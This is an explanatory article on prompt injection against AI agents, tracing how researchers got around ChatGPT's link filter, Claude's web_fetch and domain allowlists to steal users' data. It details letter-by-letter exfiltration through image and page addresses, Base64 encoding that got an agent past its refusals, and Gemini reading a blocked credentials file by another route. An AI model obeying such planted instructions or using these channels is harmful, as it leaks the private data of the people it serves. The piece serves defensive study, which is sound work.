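# Why blocklisting attack channels fails when the model reads any text

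## Prompt injection, and the three places to put a defence

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that reads text and writes replies. The attacker puts instructions into something the model will read, and the model follows them even though its user didn't ask it to. In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the conversation, usually to get around a content rule or extract the developer's hidden instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker puts them in a web page, an email or a document, and they reach the model when somebody else asks it to read that material. *Understanding prompt injections*, a guide from ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, classes the attack as social engineering because a third party misleads the model, much as a phishing email misleads a person.

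In September 2022 the data scientist Riley Goodside showed that one line inside a text for translation could make OpenAI's GPT-3 model drop the translation and print something else. The software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed calling this prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, though he later acknowledged that a Twitter user had already used the phrase that May. In most early attacks, strangers got chatbots to say silly things. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, then described the indirect form, in which the attacker needs access only to something the victim's chatbot will read, not to the chatbot itself. They demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems.

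Prompt injection became more dangerous with agents, which are models that can use tools to read mail, open web pages, run code and send messages. A deceived agent can take harmful actions with these tools, not just give a bad answer as a chatbot would.

### How a model receives its input

When a user asks an email assistant to summarise today's mail, the developer's software gives the model system instructions, which tell it its job and how to behave, followed by the user's request. The model replies with a tool call, a line of structured text requesting the messages. The software fetches them and adds them to the end of what the model has already read, and the model continues from there. This loop can run many times before the user sees anything.

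All the text an agent reads reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that software splits text into before the model processes it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, contrast this with ordinary programs, which can give each kind of input its own isolated interface. An agent keeps everything in a single memory, with written separators between the parts.

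Developers separate the parts of the input with role tags that mark each part as system instructions, the user's request, the model's own reasoning or tool output. The model is supposed to give system instructions priority over the user's request, and to treat tool output as information, never as instructions. But the tags are themselves part of the input. The model has learned in training to give them some weight, and no separate mechanism checks that it does.

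Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much weight the tags get. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activations) to tell the roles apart. Because only the tags varied, the probes could learn nothing else. They then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening and found that the style of the writing overrode the tags. The model's reasoning passages scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags and 83% with no tags. When the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags, those passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

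The same thing happened with text written like a user's request but placed inside tool tags, which is roughly how an injected email reaches the model. On three of the models tested, it scored between 79% and 88% as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. These results help explain why injected emails work, since the model internally represents an email that sounds like the user much as it represents the user's own text. Probes need access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement on closed commercial models.

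### Ways into the inbox, and ways out

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 uses this case. An attacker sends an email with a hidden line telling the agent to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the line and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker doesn't have to pick a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

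The body of an email is one inbound channel, a route by which an attacker's text can reach the model. The assistant has several others. When it opens an attachment, the contents become part of the text the model reads. Calendar entries are another channel. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which an emailed invitation let attackers locate a target, extract data and turn on a boiler. If the assistant follows a link, the model also reads the text of the page, including any that human visitors can't see. Greshake and colleagues found that invisible text on a web page could steer the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's browser.

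Pictures can also contain text. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the security team at Brave, a browser company, used screenshots to get instructions to an agent that never parsed the page itself.

Stored memory is the least obvious route. Some assistants keep notes from one session to the next, and an injection that makes the assistant copy it into those notes can act weeks later, after the user has deleted the original email. Greshake and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July 2026 it was one of four ways research teams had broken AI agents within ten days. Attackers can also combine routes. A short injection in an email can tell the model to fetch a longer one from a web page, so an email filter checks only the short one.

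An outbound channel is any action of the model or its software that an outsider can observe. Getting private data out through one is called exfiltration. The obvious example is replying to an email or forwarding it. A less obvious one is a link, because data can be written into a web address, and whoever runs the site sees the full address when someone opens it. An image is worse than a link because nobody has to click. The program that displays the assistant's answer loads the image automatically, which sends the address, including the data, to the attacker's server. A search query or a page visit can carry data in the same way.

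An injected instruction can also send data out through a form. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an attack email that outside researchers had reported the year before. The email looks like a routine follow-up to a meeting about restructuring, but partway down it tells the assistant to find an employee's name and address in the mailbox and submit them to a supposed compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked for deep research on the day's emails. OpenAI's user guide warns against broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because they make it easier for a stranger's instructions to pass as part of the task.

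In such an attack, security engineers call the attacker's way of influencing the system the source, and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context the sink. OpenAI points out that an attacker needs both. Every inbound channel is a possible source, and outbound channels are sinks. Lecture slides from UT Austin on coding agents also list the command line and cloud services as sinks, through which a deceived agent can change or delete things without any data leaving.

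### The comparison with SQL injection

The name prompt injection comes from SQL injection, a flaw that web developers have known about for nearly 30 years. Programs use SQL to query databases. A carelessly written program builds a query by combining a fixed command to look up a user with whatever name the visitor typed. If the visitor types a closing quotation mark followed by a command, the database runs that command too. In Willison's example, the command deletes the table of users.

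The remedy is the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder and passes the visitor's text separately to fill it. The database treats whatever the visitor types as a value to look up, never as a command.

Willison hoped in 2022 for the same arrangement in language models, with one slot for instructions and others for data. One OpenAI model's interface already accepted "instruction" and "input" separately, but the model didn't keep their contents apart, so injections in the input still worked. In April 2023 Willison added a note calling the idea "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture.

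The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) went further in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, considers comparing the two attacks dangerous because it leads developers to expect the same kind of fix. He accepts that they are similar. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, data is acting as an instruction, as in SQL injection.

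A database handles commands and values by different processes, so engineers can enforce a boundary between them, but a language model has only one process, predicting the next token from all the tokens so far. According to David C, detecting injections, training the model to rank instructions and marking outside text as data are all attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into misusing its access for them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they should assume a language model will remain confusable, limit the damage this can cause, and look for another tool where the remaining risk is too high.

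The premise describes current models well, but nobody has shown that a model must work this way. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes a change to the architecture itself. An ordinary model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, which is the same whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data tokens, so they differ from those of instruction tokens from the first layer on. Models with this change separated instructions from data better, even without special safety training. However, the change does not provide the guarantee of a parameterised query, because the network still has to learn what to do with the rotated tokens and can get it wrong. David C also leaves room for progress when he writes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

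### Where a defence can go

A defence against the malicious email can sit on a channel, in the model, or around the model's actions.

A channel filter inspects or blocks one route in or out and leaves the model unchanged. An inbound filter can be an injection classifier, which is a separate program or model that labels text as an attack or as harmless, or it can be sanitisation, which strips out hidden text before the model reads the message. An outbound filter can stop the mail program from loading pictures from unknown sites. A model-level defence is training that makes the model less likely to follow the planted line, whichever route the line took. Action limits are rules outside the model on what it may do and where data may go, and they still apply when the model follows the planted line. For example, an assistant that summarises messages but has no means of sending anything can't leak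 them, though it can't answer them either.

An outbound filter and an action limit both stop something on its way out, but they differ in scope. If a filter checks only image addresses, the same data may still leave in a search query. An action limit that bars an assistant from sending anything to anyone after it has read a stranger's email covers both routes. David C relays a short version of this idea from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's.

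The research literature divides in much the same way. Wang and colleagues sorted 41 papers by where the defence intervenes, and put 18 at the text level, seven in the model and 16 at the execution level. Their text level covers only the model's own input and output, so it is narrower than the channel filters described here. They also tested eight defences, and none combined trustworthiness, usefulness and speed.

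Companies combine these defences. Anthropic trains its models to resist injection, runs probes on tool results before the model acts on them, and in its "auto mode" adds a classifier that blocks dangerous-looking tool calls. The classifier checks the model's actions, but it can still misjudge them. David C recommends safeguards that don't depend on a language model.

Many channel filters use either a blocklist, which forbids what it names and permits the rest, or an allowlist, which permits only what it names. A blocklist for the inbox might reject any email containing a phrase known from earlier attacks. David C advises caution about this technique because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. The restructuring email is hard to blocklist because it has no telltale phrase. OpenAI compares catching such a message to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

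Nobody has to foresee an attack to write an allowlist, but everything on the list must be harmless even when an attacker uses it. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a talk in which the security researcher Ariel Fogel described attacks that an allowlist had made easier, because the commands the attacker needed were already approved.

### Counting the attacks that work

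The usual score for a defence is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get through, but it is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's measurements of a model from November 2025. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. An attacker with ten attempts got through at least once in 33.6% of cases, and one with a hundred did so in 63%.

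If each attempt had the same independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 4.7%, that is 38% at ten attempts and more than 99% at a hundred. The measured rates are lower, and much lower at a hundred attempts, which suggests that attacks nearly always fail in some situations and succeed early in others. The rate for k attempts therefore has to be measured, because it can't be calculated from the rate for one.

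Newer models do far better on this kind of test. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that only 0.1% of single attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 on a Gray Swan benchmark of 37 scenarios. The rate rose to 0.7% for ten attempts and 1.0% for fifteen. Those attacks came from a fixed collection, and an adaptive attacker, who probes the defence and adjusts, is a harder test. Gray Swan also built an automated adaptive attacker, which gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5 with its reasoning switched on, only 0.3% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker got through at least once in seven of the 40 scenarios. A version of the attacker trained for longer, tested on the same model and scenarios, succeeded in 19% of attempts and in 36 scenarios. Anthropic considers this a deliberately permissive test, since real attackers can rarely rehearse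 on the exact system they mean to attack, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

Whether an attack success rate is low enough depends on what it is compared with. Willison (2025) rejects the argument that a defence which works 99% of the time is worthwhile because no security fix is perfect. He replies that parameterised queries protect him completely from SQL injection. His objection has some force for email. If Fable 5.1's 0.1% rate carried over to real mail, an attacker who sent one message to each of a thousand inboxes could expect to get into one of them.

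## ChatGPT's link filter and how it was bypassed, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has been repairing ChatGPT's filter on web addresses since December 2023, and outside researchers have published a way around nearly every version. The filter covers only one outbound channel, the address that a browser or an agent sends when it loads an image or opens a page. In the attacks below, the model has already accepted the planted instructions, so the filter has to stop the data from leaving.

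### An image address that carries data

ChatGPT writes its answers in Markdown, a plain-text formatting notation that can include images. An attacker can inject an instruction for the model to summarise the conversation and add the summary to the address of an image on the attacker's server. The user's browser loads the image automatically, which sends the summary to the attacker. The image can be a single pixel, so the user sees nothing odd.

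Roman Samoilenko found this at the end of March 2023. In his version, which Willison (2023) publicised, a website secretly added the instructions to text that the victim copied and pasted into ChatGPT. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, found the flaw independently a few days later and showed that the victim didn't need to paste anything if ChatGPT was using a plugin, an add-on that could fetch web pages or video transcripts. Rehberger reported it to OpenAI on 9 April 2023. He recounts in *ChatGPT Plugins* that OpenAI replied that displaying images was a feature and that it planned no changes.

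Microsoft's Bing Chat had the same flaw. According to the timeline in Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, Rehberger reported it on 8 April and Microsoft fixed it on 15 June. (He later gave the month as May, but the earlier timeline has exact dates.) Microsoft used a Content Security Policy, a website's list of the domains from which the browser may load images and other material. Rehberger saw that Bing Chat's policy allowed images from a handful of Bing addresses.

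That September he showed that an attacker could steal a conversation by extracting only a link to it. Some plugins could turn a conversation into a document, a diagram or a video, store it online and return a link. The attacker couldn't guess the link, so the injected instruction told ChatGPT to send it out through an image address. Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT* gives an example in which the link ended in an eight-character code and led to a page containing the conversation.

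In November he reported a custom version of ChatGPT that asked people for personal details and sent them out through hidden images. OpenAI closed the ticket after two days as "Not Applicable", according to Embrace The Red's *Malicious ChatGPT Agents*, so he published a demonstration.

### The url_safe check

In December 2023, OpenAI reversed its position and began checking image addresses. Before the ChatGPT website loaded an image, it sent the address to an OpenAI service called url_safe. If the service returned "false", the browser didn't load the image.

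Rehberger tested url_safe on its first day. The day before, he had used the old flaw to collect a consenting volunteer's conversation. As he describes in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, url_safe rejected a URL containing an email address but still passed some images from his own website. He made 36 image URLs, one for each letter and digit, and nine got through. The image for "a" loaded but the one for "d" did not, and he couldn't find out why. He used the characters that worked to spell out "hi" to his server.

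OpenAI did not publish its criteria for url_safe, whereas outsiders can read a Content Security Policy. Rehberger asked the company to publish them and to cap the number of images in a reply. Willison (2023) called the fix "half-baked" and expected attackers to hide data in subdomains or file names, as Rehberger's single-letter images already did.

Each ChatGPT app called url_safe itself, so OpenAI also had to build the check into each one separately. The iPhone app lacked it at first. According to Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, OpenAI added the check to the iOS and macOS apps only in September 2024, nine months after adding it to the website.

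### Trusted sites that pass data on

In October 2024 Rehberger reported several more bypasses, some of which he presented at Black Hat Europe. He looked for a site that url_safe would accept, that took data in an ordinary page request, and where the attacker could read the data it received.

GitHub, the code-hosting site, failed the last condition because only its owner, Microsoft, can read its server logs. Rehberger instead used GitHub to send commands to ChatGPT. He planted an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory that made it fetch new commands from a series of numbered GitHub pages. He needed more than one page because ChatGPT kept copies of pages it had already read and would have kept rereading the first commands.

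To send data out, he used windows.net, a Microsoft domain on which anyone can rent storage. The renter can read a log of every request, including whatever the model has written into the address. In August 2025, ten months after his report, he still had not heard of a fix. He published the bypass in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* and used it there to extract a user's recent chat history.

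The security company Tenable reported another bypass on 10 December 2024. Its researchers found that url_safe always accepted addresses on bing.com. Each Bing search result links to a bing.com address that redirects the browser to the listed site, so every website in Bing's index had an address that url_safe accepted. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* lists the company's requests for updates up to 4 March 2025, with no fix by then.

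Attackers could not add data to these redirect addresses by altering them. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (November 2025) described a workaround in which Tenable got Bing to index one page for each letter of the alphabet. An injected instruction then made ChatGPT display the links to those pages in the order that spelled out the secret.

Tenable also had to get around a separation between two models. ChatGPT used a second model, SearchGPT, to read web pages. SearchGPT had no access to the user's memories or conversation, so it could not leak them. Tenable planted a comment under a blog post, and the comment made SearchGPT end its summary with instructions for ChatGPT. When the user sent another message, ChatGPT reread the conversation, found the instructions in what looked like its own earlier answer, and followed them. A display bug let Tenable hide the instructions from the user.

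OpenAI tightened the check in the summer of 2025. It told Tenable on 11 July that it had improved the feature, according to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025). Rehberger dates the changes that stopped his published attacks to around August. But Tenable found that several of its attacks still worked after ChatGPT moved to GPT-5 that month.

### ShadowLeak and the ban on building addresses

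Until then, url_safe had mainly covered links and images that ChatGPT displayed to the user. When an agent opens a page itself, OpenAI's servers send the request, and the security company Radware found no comparable restriction there. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on deep research, a ChatGPT mode that reads many sources before writing a report, while it was connected to a Gmail account. The attack used the restructuring email that OpenAI later reproduced, which contained instructions for the agent to add an employee's details to a web address on the attacker's server.

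Radware needed several attempts to get the agent to send the data out. The agent refused a plain request, and refused again when the email presented it as the user's own wish. Naming the browsing tool and telling the agent to retry after failures sometimes worked, but the agent often left out the personal data. The researchers then told it to convert the data to Base64 first, supposedly for security. Base64 is a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and anyone can reverse it. This worked in every Radware test, though OpenAI later put the email's success rate at about half. According to Radware, the model encoded the data before the request reached the software that carried it out, so that software received only a harmless-looking string.

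Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and marked it as resolved on 3 September. The flaw became public on 18 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*. The attack no longer worked by then.

OpenAI also introduced a stricter rule that let ChatGPT open an address only exactly as it had received it. ChatGPT refused to add anything to the address, even when explicitly told to. This was a better idea than searching addresses for secrets, because a filter that looks for names and phone numbers will miss them if they are encoded in Base64, whereas the new rule prevented ChatGPT from adding data in any encoding.

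Radware got around the new rule within weeks. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the malicious email contains a list of addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. ChatGPT found the private data and opened the matching addresses one after another, without building or changing any of them. Requests can reach a server out of order, so the researchers also made a separate address for each character in each position. A block of b characters takes 36 × b addresses, not counting spaces.

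Rehberger leaked text letter by letter in December 2023, and Tenable reported its bing.com bypass a year later. The rule against altering addresses did not prevent letter-by-letter leaks, even though OpenAI had known about the method for 21 months when Radware submitted its report.

ZombieAgent also got past two restrictions on ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT couldn't use its memory in a chat where it had already used a connector, which is its link to an outside account such as Gmail. It also couldn't open an attacker's web addresses if they were stored in memory. In Radware's attack, a file shared with ChatGPT planted a memory telling it to read a particular email whenever the user sent a message. ChatGPT then used its memory before Gmail, which was allowed, and got the addresses from the email rather than from memory.

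Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025, and the bug-bounty platform Bugcrowd reproduced it four days later. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after the report, but Radware doesn't describe the fix. Some accounts date ZombieAgent to January 2026 because Radware made it public on 8 January. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* and SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* match this timeline.

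### Addresses that a crawler has already seen

On 28 January 2026 OpenAI described a different kind of rule in a technical paper and a blog post, *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). The rule relies on an index of public web addresses built by a crawler, a program that finds pages by following links. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before ChatGPT automatically loads a page or an image, the software checks whether the exact address is in the index. If it is, ChatGPT loads it. If not, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

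OpenAI didn't say when it began applying the rule. Rehberger connects it to the August 2025 changes, so OpenAI may have deployed it well before publishing the post.

A reputation check considers who runs a site, which isn't enough to prevent leaks. The earlier bypasses leaked data through windows.net and bing.com, both run by Microsoft. OpenAI says lists of trusted sites fall short partly because of redirects. It adds that a strict list produces frequent warnings, which teach people to click through without thinking.

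The index check applies to the whole address. Suppose an injected instruction tells ChatGPT to add the user's phone number to an address on windows.net. The domain is reputable, but nobody has published that address, so the crawler hasn't indexed it and ChatGPT won't load it automatically. Encoding the number doesn't help the attacker, because the result is still a new address. A redirect doesn't help either, because the number would have to be in the first address. An address that was public before the conversation, and that the crawler found without access to the conversation, can't have been made from the user's data.

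The rule is meant only to stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that a page is truthful, that it contains no harmful instructions, or that browsing is safe in general. It describes the rule as one layer among several. An attacker can still deceive the model and try any other outbound channel the model has.

Some data can leave through permitted addresses too. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger notes that his letter-by-letter trick from 2023 still applies, and that OpenAI's paper acknowledges it. The addresses must now be in OpenAI's index, but anyone with a fairly large website probably has 36 indexed pages already. An injected instruction can assign a character to each, or assign meanings to thousands of pages. The rule makes ZombieAgent harder, because newly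 created addresses fail until the crawler has visited them. Rehberger considers the rule a significant improvement.

He also worries that some developers at OpenAI won't know about the rule or won't use it, which is how the mobile apps came to lack url_safe. PromptArmor, a security company, found a similar gap in OpenAI's tools for developers. An app built on an OpenAI model caught a malicious answer and didn't display it. But when the developer opened the flagged conversation in OpenAI's log viewer, the viewer displayed the answer's image and sent the data out.

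### How much a choice of address can leak

If an attacker has N pages in the index and a deceived model opens one of them, the attacker can see in the server log which page it was. Each fetch therefore conveys one of N possible messages, or log₂ N bits of information. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, or about 20 bits. With ten addresses, one for each digit from 0 to 9, each fetch carries 3.3 bits and the code takes six fetches. With 1,024 addresses, each fetch carries 10 bits and the code takes two fetches.

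The last column below applies the same calculation to a link code like the one in Rehberger's 2023 plugin attack. Eight characters, each a digit or an uppercase or lowercase letter, hold about 48 bits.

| Permitted addresses | Bits per fetch | Fetches for a six-digit code | Fetches for an eight-character link code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 20 | 48 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 6 | 15 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 4 | 10 |
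| 1,024 | 10.0 | 2 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1 | 3 |

Long documents are slow to steal this way, but passwords, login codes and private links are short. Five fetches could give an attacker the link code, and the page it opens might hold a whole conversation.

Extra addresses help the attacker less and less, because doubling their number adds only one bit per fetch. To leak the six-digit code in one fetch instead of two, the attacker needs a million indexed pages instead of a thousand.

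A cap on fetches limits how much an attacker can learn. With N addresses to choose from and at most F fetches in a session, the attacker learns roughly F × log₂ N bits. (The exact figure is slightly higher, because stopping early also reveals information.) With ten addresses and a cap of three, about 10 bits leak, which is half the login code and leaves about a thousand possibilities to try. With 1,024 addresses and the same cap, 30 bits leak, which is more than the whole code. So the defender can't work out the loss from the cap without some idea of how many indexed pages an attacker controls.

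A cap of three would also make a research agent unworkable, since it may need to read dozens of pages for one question. An attacker with 36 addresses could collect 55 characters from 55 fetches. A separate cap for each website would restrict the agent less, but attackers can spread their pages over several sites.

Rehberger suggests stopping the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, or keeping a copy of each page for a few minutes so that a second visit sends no request. With ten addresses, each usable once, there are just under ten million possible sequences of visits, so a session can leak at most 23 bits. If the requests arrive out of order, the attacker learns only which pages the model opened, and the limit falls to 10 bits.

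But ZombieAgent's numbered addresses get around both obstacles. An attacker who prepares ten addresses for each position in a six-digit login code, 60 in all, can read the code from six fetches in any order, without any address being visited twice. Banning repeat visits therefore makes the attacker prepare more pages, but it does little to limit how much data leaks unless there is also a cap on fetches.

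These figures assume that the model never picks the wrong address. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, measured a related leak in which nobody tells the agent to reveal anything. The attacker's page offers links on different subjects, and the agent reveals what the user has asked about by following the one that suits its task. The attacker identified the agent's need 93.8% of the time with four links and 50% of the time with 16. If the errors were spread evenly over the wrong answers, the attacker learned about 1.6 bits per fetch with four links but only 1.0 with 16. Errors like these give little protection against something like ZombieAgent, where the model only has to look up a letter in a list.

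Liang and colleagues got further by asking a series of narrower questions, each based on the agent's last choice. Their system recovered the main concepts in users' queries with an average F1 score of 0.89, where 1 means finding every concept and adding no wrong ones. Four existing defences, including text filters and a system that tracks where private data flows, lowered scores by no more than 0.03. None of the four was an index check like OpenAI's, which would block newly made addresses but not a stock of pages the crawler had already visited.

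Their own remedy is to have the software download a fixed number of pages, chosen independently of the user's data, and let the agent pick what it needs from the local copies. The attacker no longer sees the agent's choice directly, and the F1 score fell to 0.39. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) points out that an agent that can send anything at all can still leak one bit by sending or not sending. The paper's stated aim is to make the leak too small to be useful and to measure what remains.

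### The same gap in Claude's web_fetch

Anthropic had built a similar rule into web_fetch, the tool its Claude models use to open pages. When the tool came out in September 2025, Willison (2025) highlighted that Claude couldn't fetch addresses it had made up, which blocks the usual attack of adding private data to an attacker's address. He also saw a weakness, which was that the tool accepted any address in a user's message, and developers often paste outside text into those messages.

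In July 2026 Ayush Paul found a different gap. Claude could open addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned, but it could also follow links on pages it had already fetched (Willison, 2026). Paul built a website with a false requirement that AI assistants provide the user's name before entering. Instructions on the site told Claude to find the user's profile by going through an alphabetical directory one letter at a time. Each page linked to the possible next letters, so the addresses Claude requested spelled out the answer. The site showed these instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the attack harder for others to notice. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude had kept in its memory of past conversations.

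Each fetch conveys one of 26 letters, or about 4.7 bits, so a ten-letter name takes ten fetches. Paul's server could create each new set of links as Claude reached it. Under OpenAI's rule, an attacker would have had to prepare those pages and wait for a crawler to visit them.

web_fetch could only read pages, not submit anything to them. That was no protection, as the blogger dyb, in *The Read-Only Lie*, observes, because the addresses it requested carried the data out. By dyb's account, Paul published on 9 July, and Anthropic confirmed the problem through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne. Anthropic paid no bounty, on the grounds that its own staff had already found the flaw.

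Anthropic closed the gap by stopping web_fetch from following links on the pages it fetches. This makes Claude less useful, since it can't open a reference on a page it is reading unless the user supplies the address or a search returns it. Claude can still open addresses from search results, so an attacker who got a set of pages into those results could still learn something from which one Claude opened.

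## Lists of trusted domains

A list of trusted domains is simpler to run than a check on whole addresses, which ChatGPT and Claude's web_fetch now use. The developer only has to list the hosts an assistant may contact, while checking whole addresses requires the software to track where each one came from. But between 2023 and 2026, researchers repeatedly extracted private data from AI products through domains on the developers' own lists.

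A developer who lists a domain treats its host as safe, usually because a reputable company runs it. But the list prevents leaks only if no address on a listed host passes data to a stranger. Reputable companies run many services that do this, such as rented server space, web forms and file storage open to anyone with an account. ChatGPT's link filter had this problem with windows.net, where Microsoft rents out storage. A company can also let a listed domain lapse, and whoever buys it then gets its place on the list.

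One leaky address is enough. The developer therefore has to understand every function of every listed host, including functions that the owner adds later.

### Shared hosting

Writer is a writing assistant for businesses. Its Content Security Policy allowed images from any address ending in cloudfront.net, the domain of Amazon's content delivery network, which delivers files for other companies. Any Amazon customer can get a cloudfront.net address and read the log of requests to it, so by listing the whole domain, Writer trusted all of those customers.

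In PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Writer.com via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2023), a user uploads a file of client data and adds a web page as a source for a report. The page contains instructions in white text for the model to display an image and put the file's contents in the image's address. The image is on cloudfront.net, a trusted domain, so the browser loads it, and the client data appears in the attacker's log.

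PromptArmor reported this on 29 November 2023. Writer replied on 5 December that it wasn't a security issue, because real customer accounts had no access to websites. PromptArmor answered that paid accounts had the same flaw and published its findings on 15 December. By 19 December Writer had stopped displaying images and clickable links, which closed the channel for everyone.

### Services that store or forward what they receive

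A list of trusted domains can include a site built to record requests. Google's Antigravity is a code editor in which AI agents write and test programs. The default allowlist for its browser agent included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and see the requests sent to it. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes an attack in which an online programming guide contained instructions in tiny type. Following them, Google's Gemini model collected code and login credentials, wrote them into a webhook.site address and had the browser agent open it.

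Antigravity had a second filter, which stopped Gemini's file-reading tool from opening the credentials file. Gemini printed the file with a terminal command instead. PromptArmor didn't report the attack to Google, because Antigravity already warned new users about data exfiltration. Willison noted in November 2025 that Google's bug-bounty page listed leaks through the browser agent as a known issue that the company was working to fix.

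The email program Superhuman allowed images from docs.google.com, which hosts Google Forms as well as documents. A form's creator can write a link that submits a prefilled answer when opened, and a browser opens the link when it tries to load it as an image. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* shows how a malicious email, which the user never had to open, got the assistant to put other emails into such a link. A single answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails to the attacker's form.

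PromptArmor reported the leak on the evening of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on the Monday and released a first patch on the Tuesday. More patches followed, the last on 11 January 2026, a day before publication. The list also left a gap because it covered only what the browser displayed. Superhuman's agent could open web pages at any address to answer questions, so an attacker didn't need Google Forms. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes how it used the form trick again in April 2026 to get emails out of OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI has since fixed that leak.

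Anthropic's own domain served the same purpose in an attack on Claude. Claude runs code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that by default can reach only a short list of domains. The first domain on the list was api.anthropic.com, which programs use to access Anthropic's services. One of those services stores files in the account whose key comes with the request. Rehberger planted instructions that contained an attacker's key, and Claude uploaded the user's last conversation to the attacker's account. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* gives the limit as 30 megabytes per upload. An agent would need about 46 million fetches to send that much letter by letter, with 36 addresses to choose from.

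Rehberger reported this on 25 October 2025, and Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope. Five days later the company said closing it had been a mistake. The route was still open in January 2026, when Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for everyday office work. Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed Cowork sending a user's loan estimate to an attacker. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, but Claude Opus 4.5, which resists injection better, leaked customer records in another test.

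Anthropic fixed the problem without removing the domain from the list. According to InfoQ (2026), requests from the sandbox now go through a proxy that accepts only the session's own access token, so an attacker's key no longer works. Rehberger had suggested a similar restriction in October, under which the sandbox would let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. InfoQ concludes that listing a domain grants access to every function reachable through it.

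A listed host can also forward data without storing it. GitHub's policy for Copilot Chat, its coding assistant, blocked images from domains that GitHub didn't own. But GitHub shows outside images on project pages through a proxy called Camo, which fetches each image and serves it from a GitHub address. GitHub cryptographically signs each Camo address, so an injected instruction can't make Copilot build a new one with data in it.

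Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes a way around the signed addresses used by Camo, GitHub's image proxy, which the company discovered in June 2025. Its researcher had GitHub sign a separate image address for every letter and symbol, then put them all in a hidden comment on a proposed code change. When another user asked Copilot about the change, Copilot spelled out private text as a row of invisible images, and Camo fetched them one by one from the researcher's server. Copilot can read whatever the user can, so the attack reached private projects, and the stolen text included a description of an unpatched vulnerability. The signatures verified each address but not the order of the addresses. GitHub fixed the flaw on 14 August 2025 by stopping Copilot Chat from displaying images. ZombieAgent later used the order of addresses to get past OpenAI's rule against altering links. In EchoLeak,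 an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a Microsoft Teams proxy forwarded data in much the same way as Camo.

### Redirects and lapsed ownership

A redirect can also get past a list, because a listed host can send the browser to another site, as bing.com did in Tenable's attack on ChatGPT. OpenAI gave this as one reason for not relying on trusted sites. The remedy is to check every address in the redirect chain, which works only if all of them are on the list and none leaks data.

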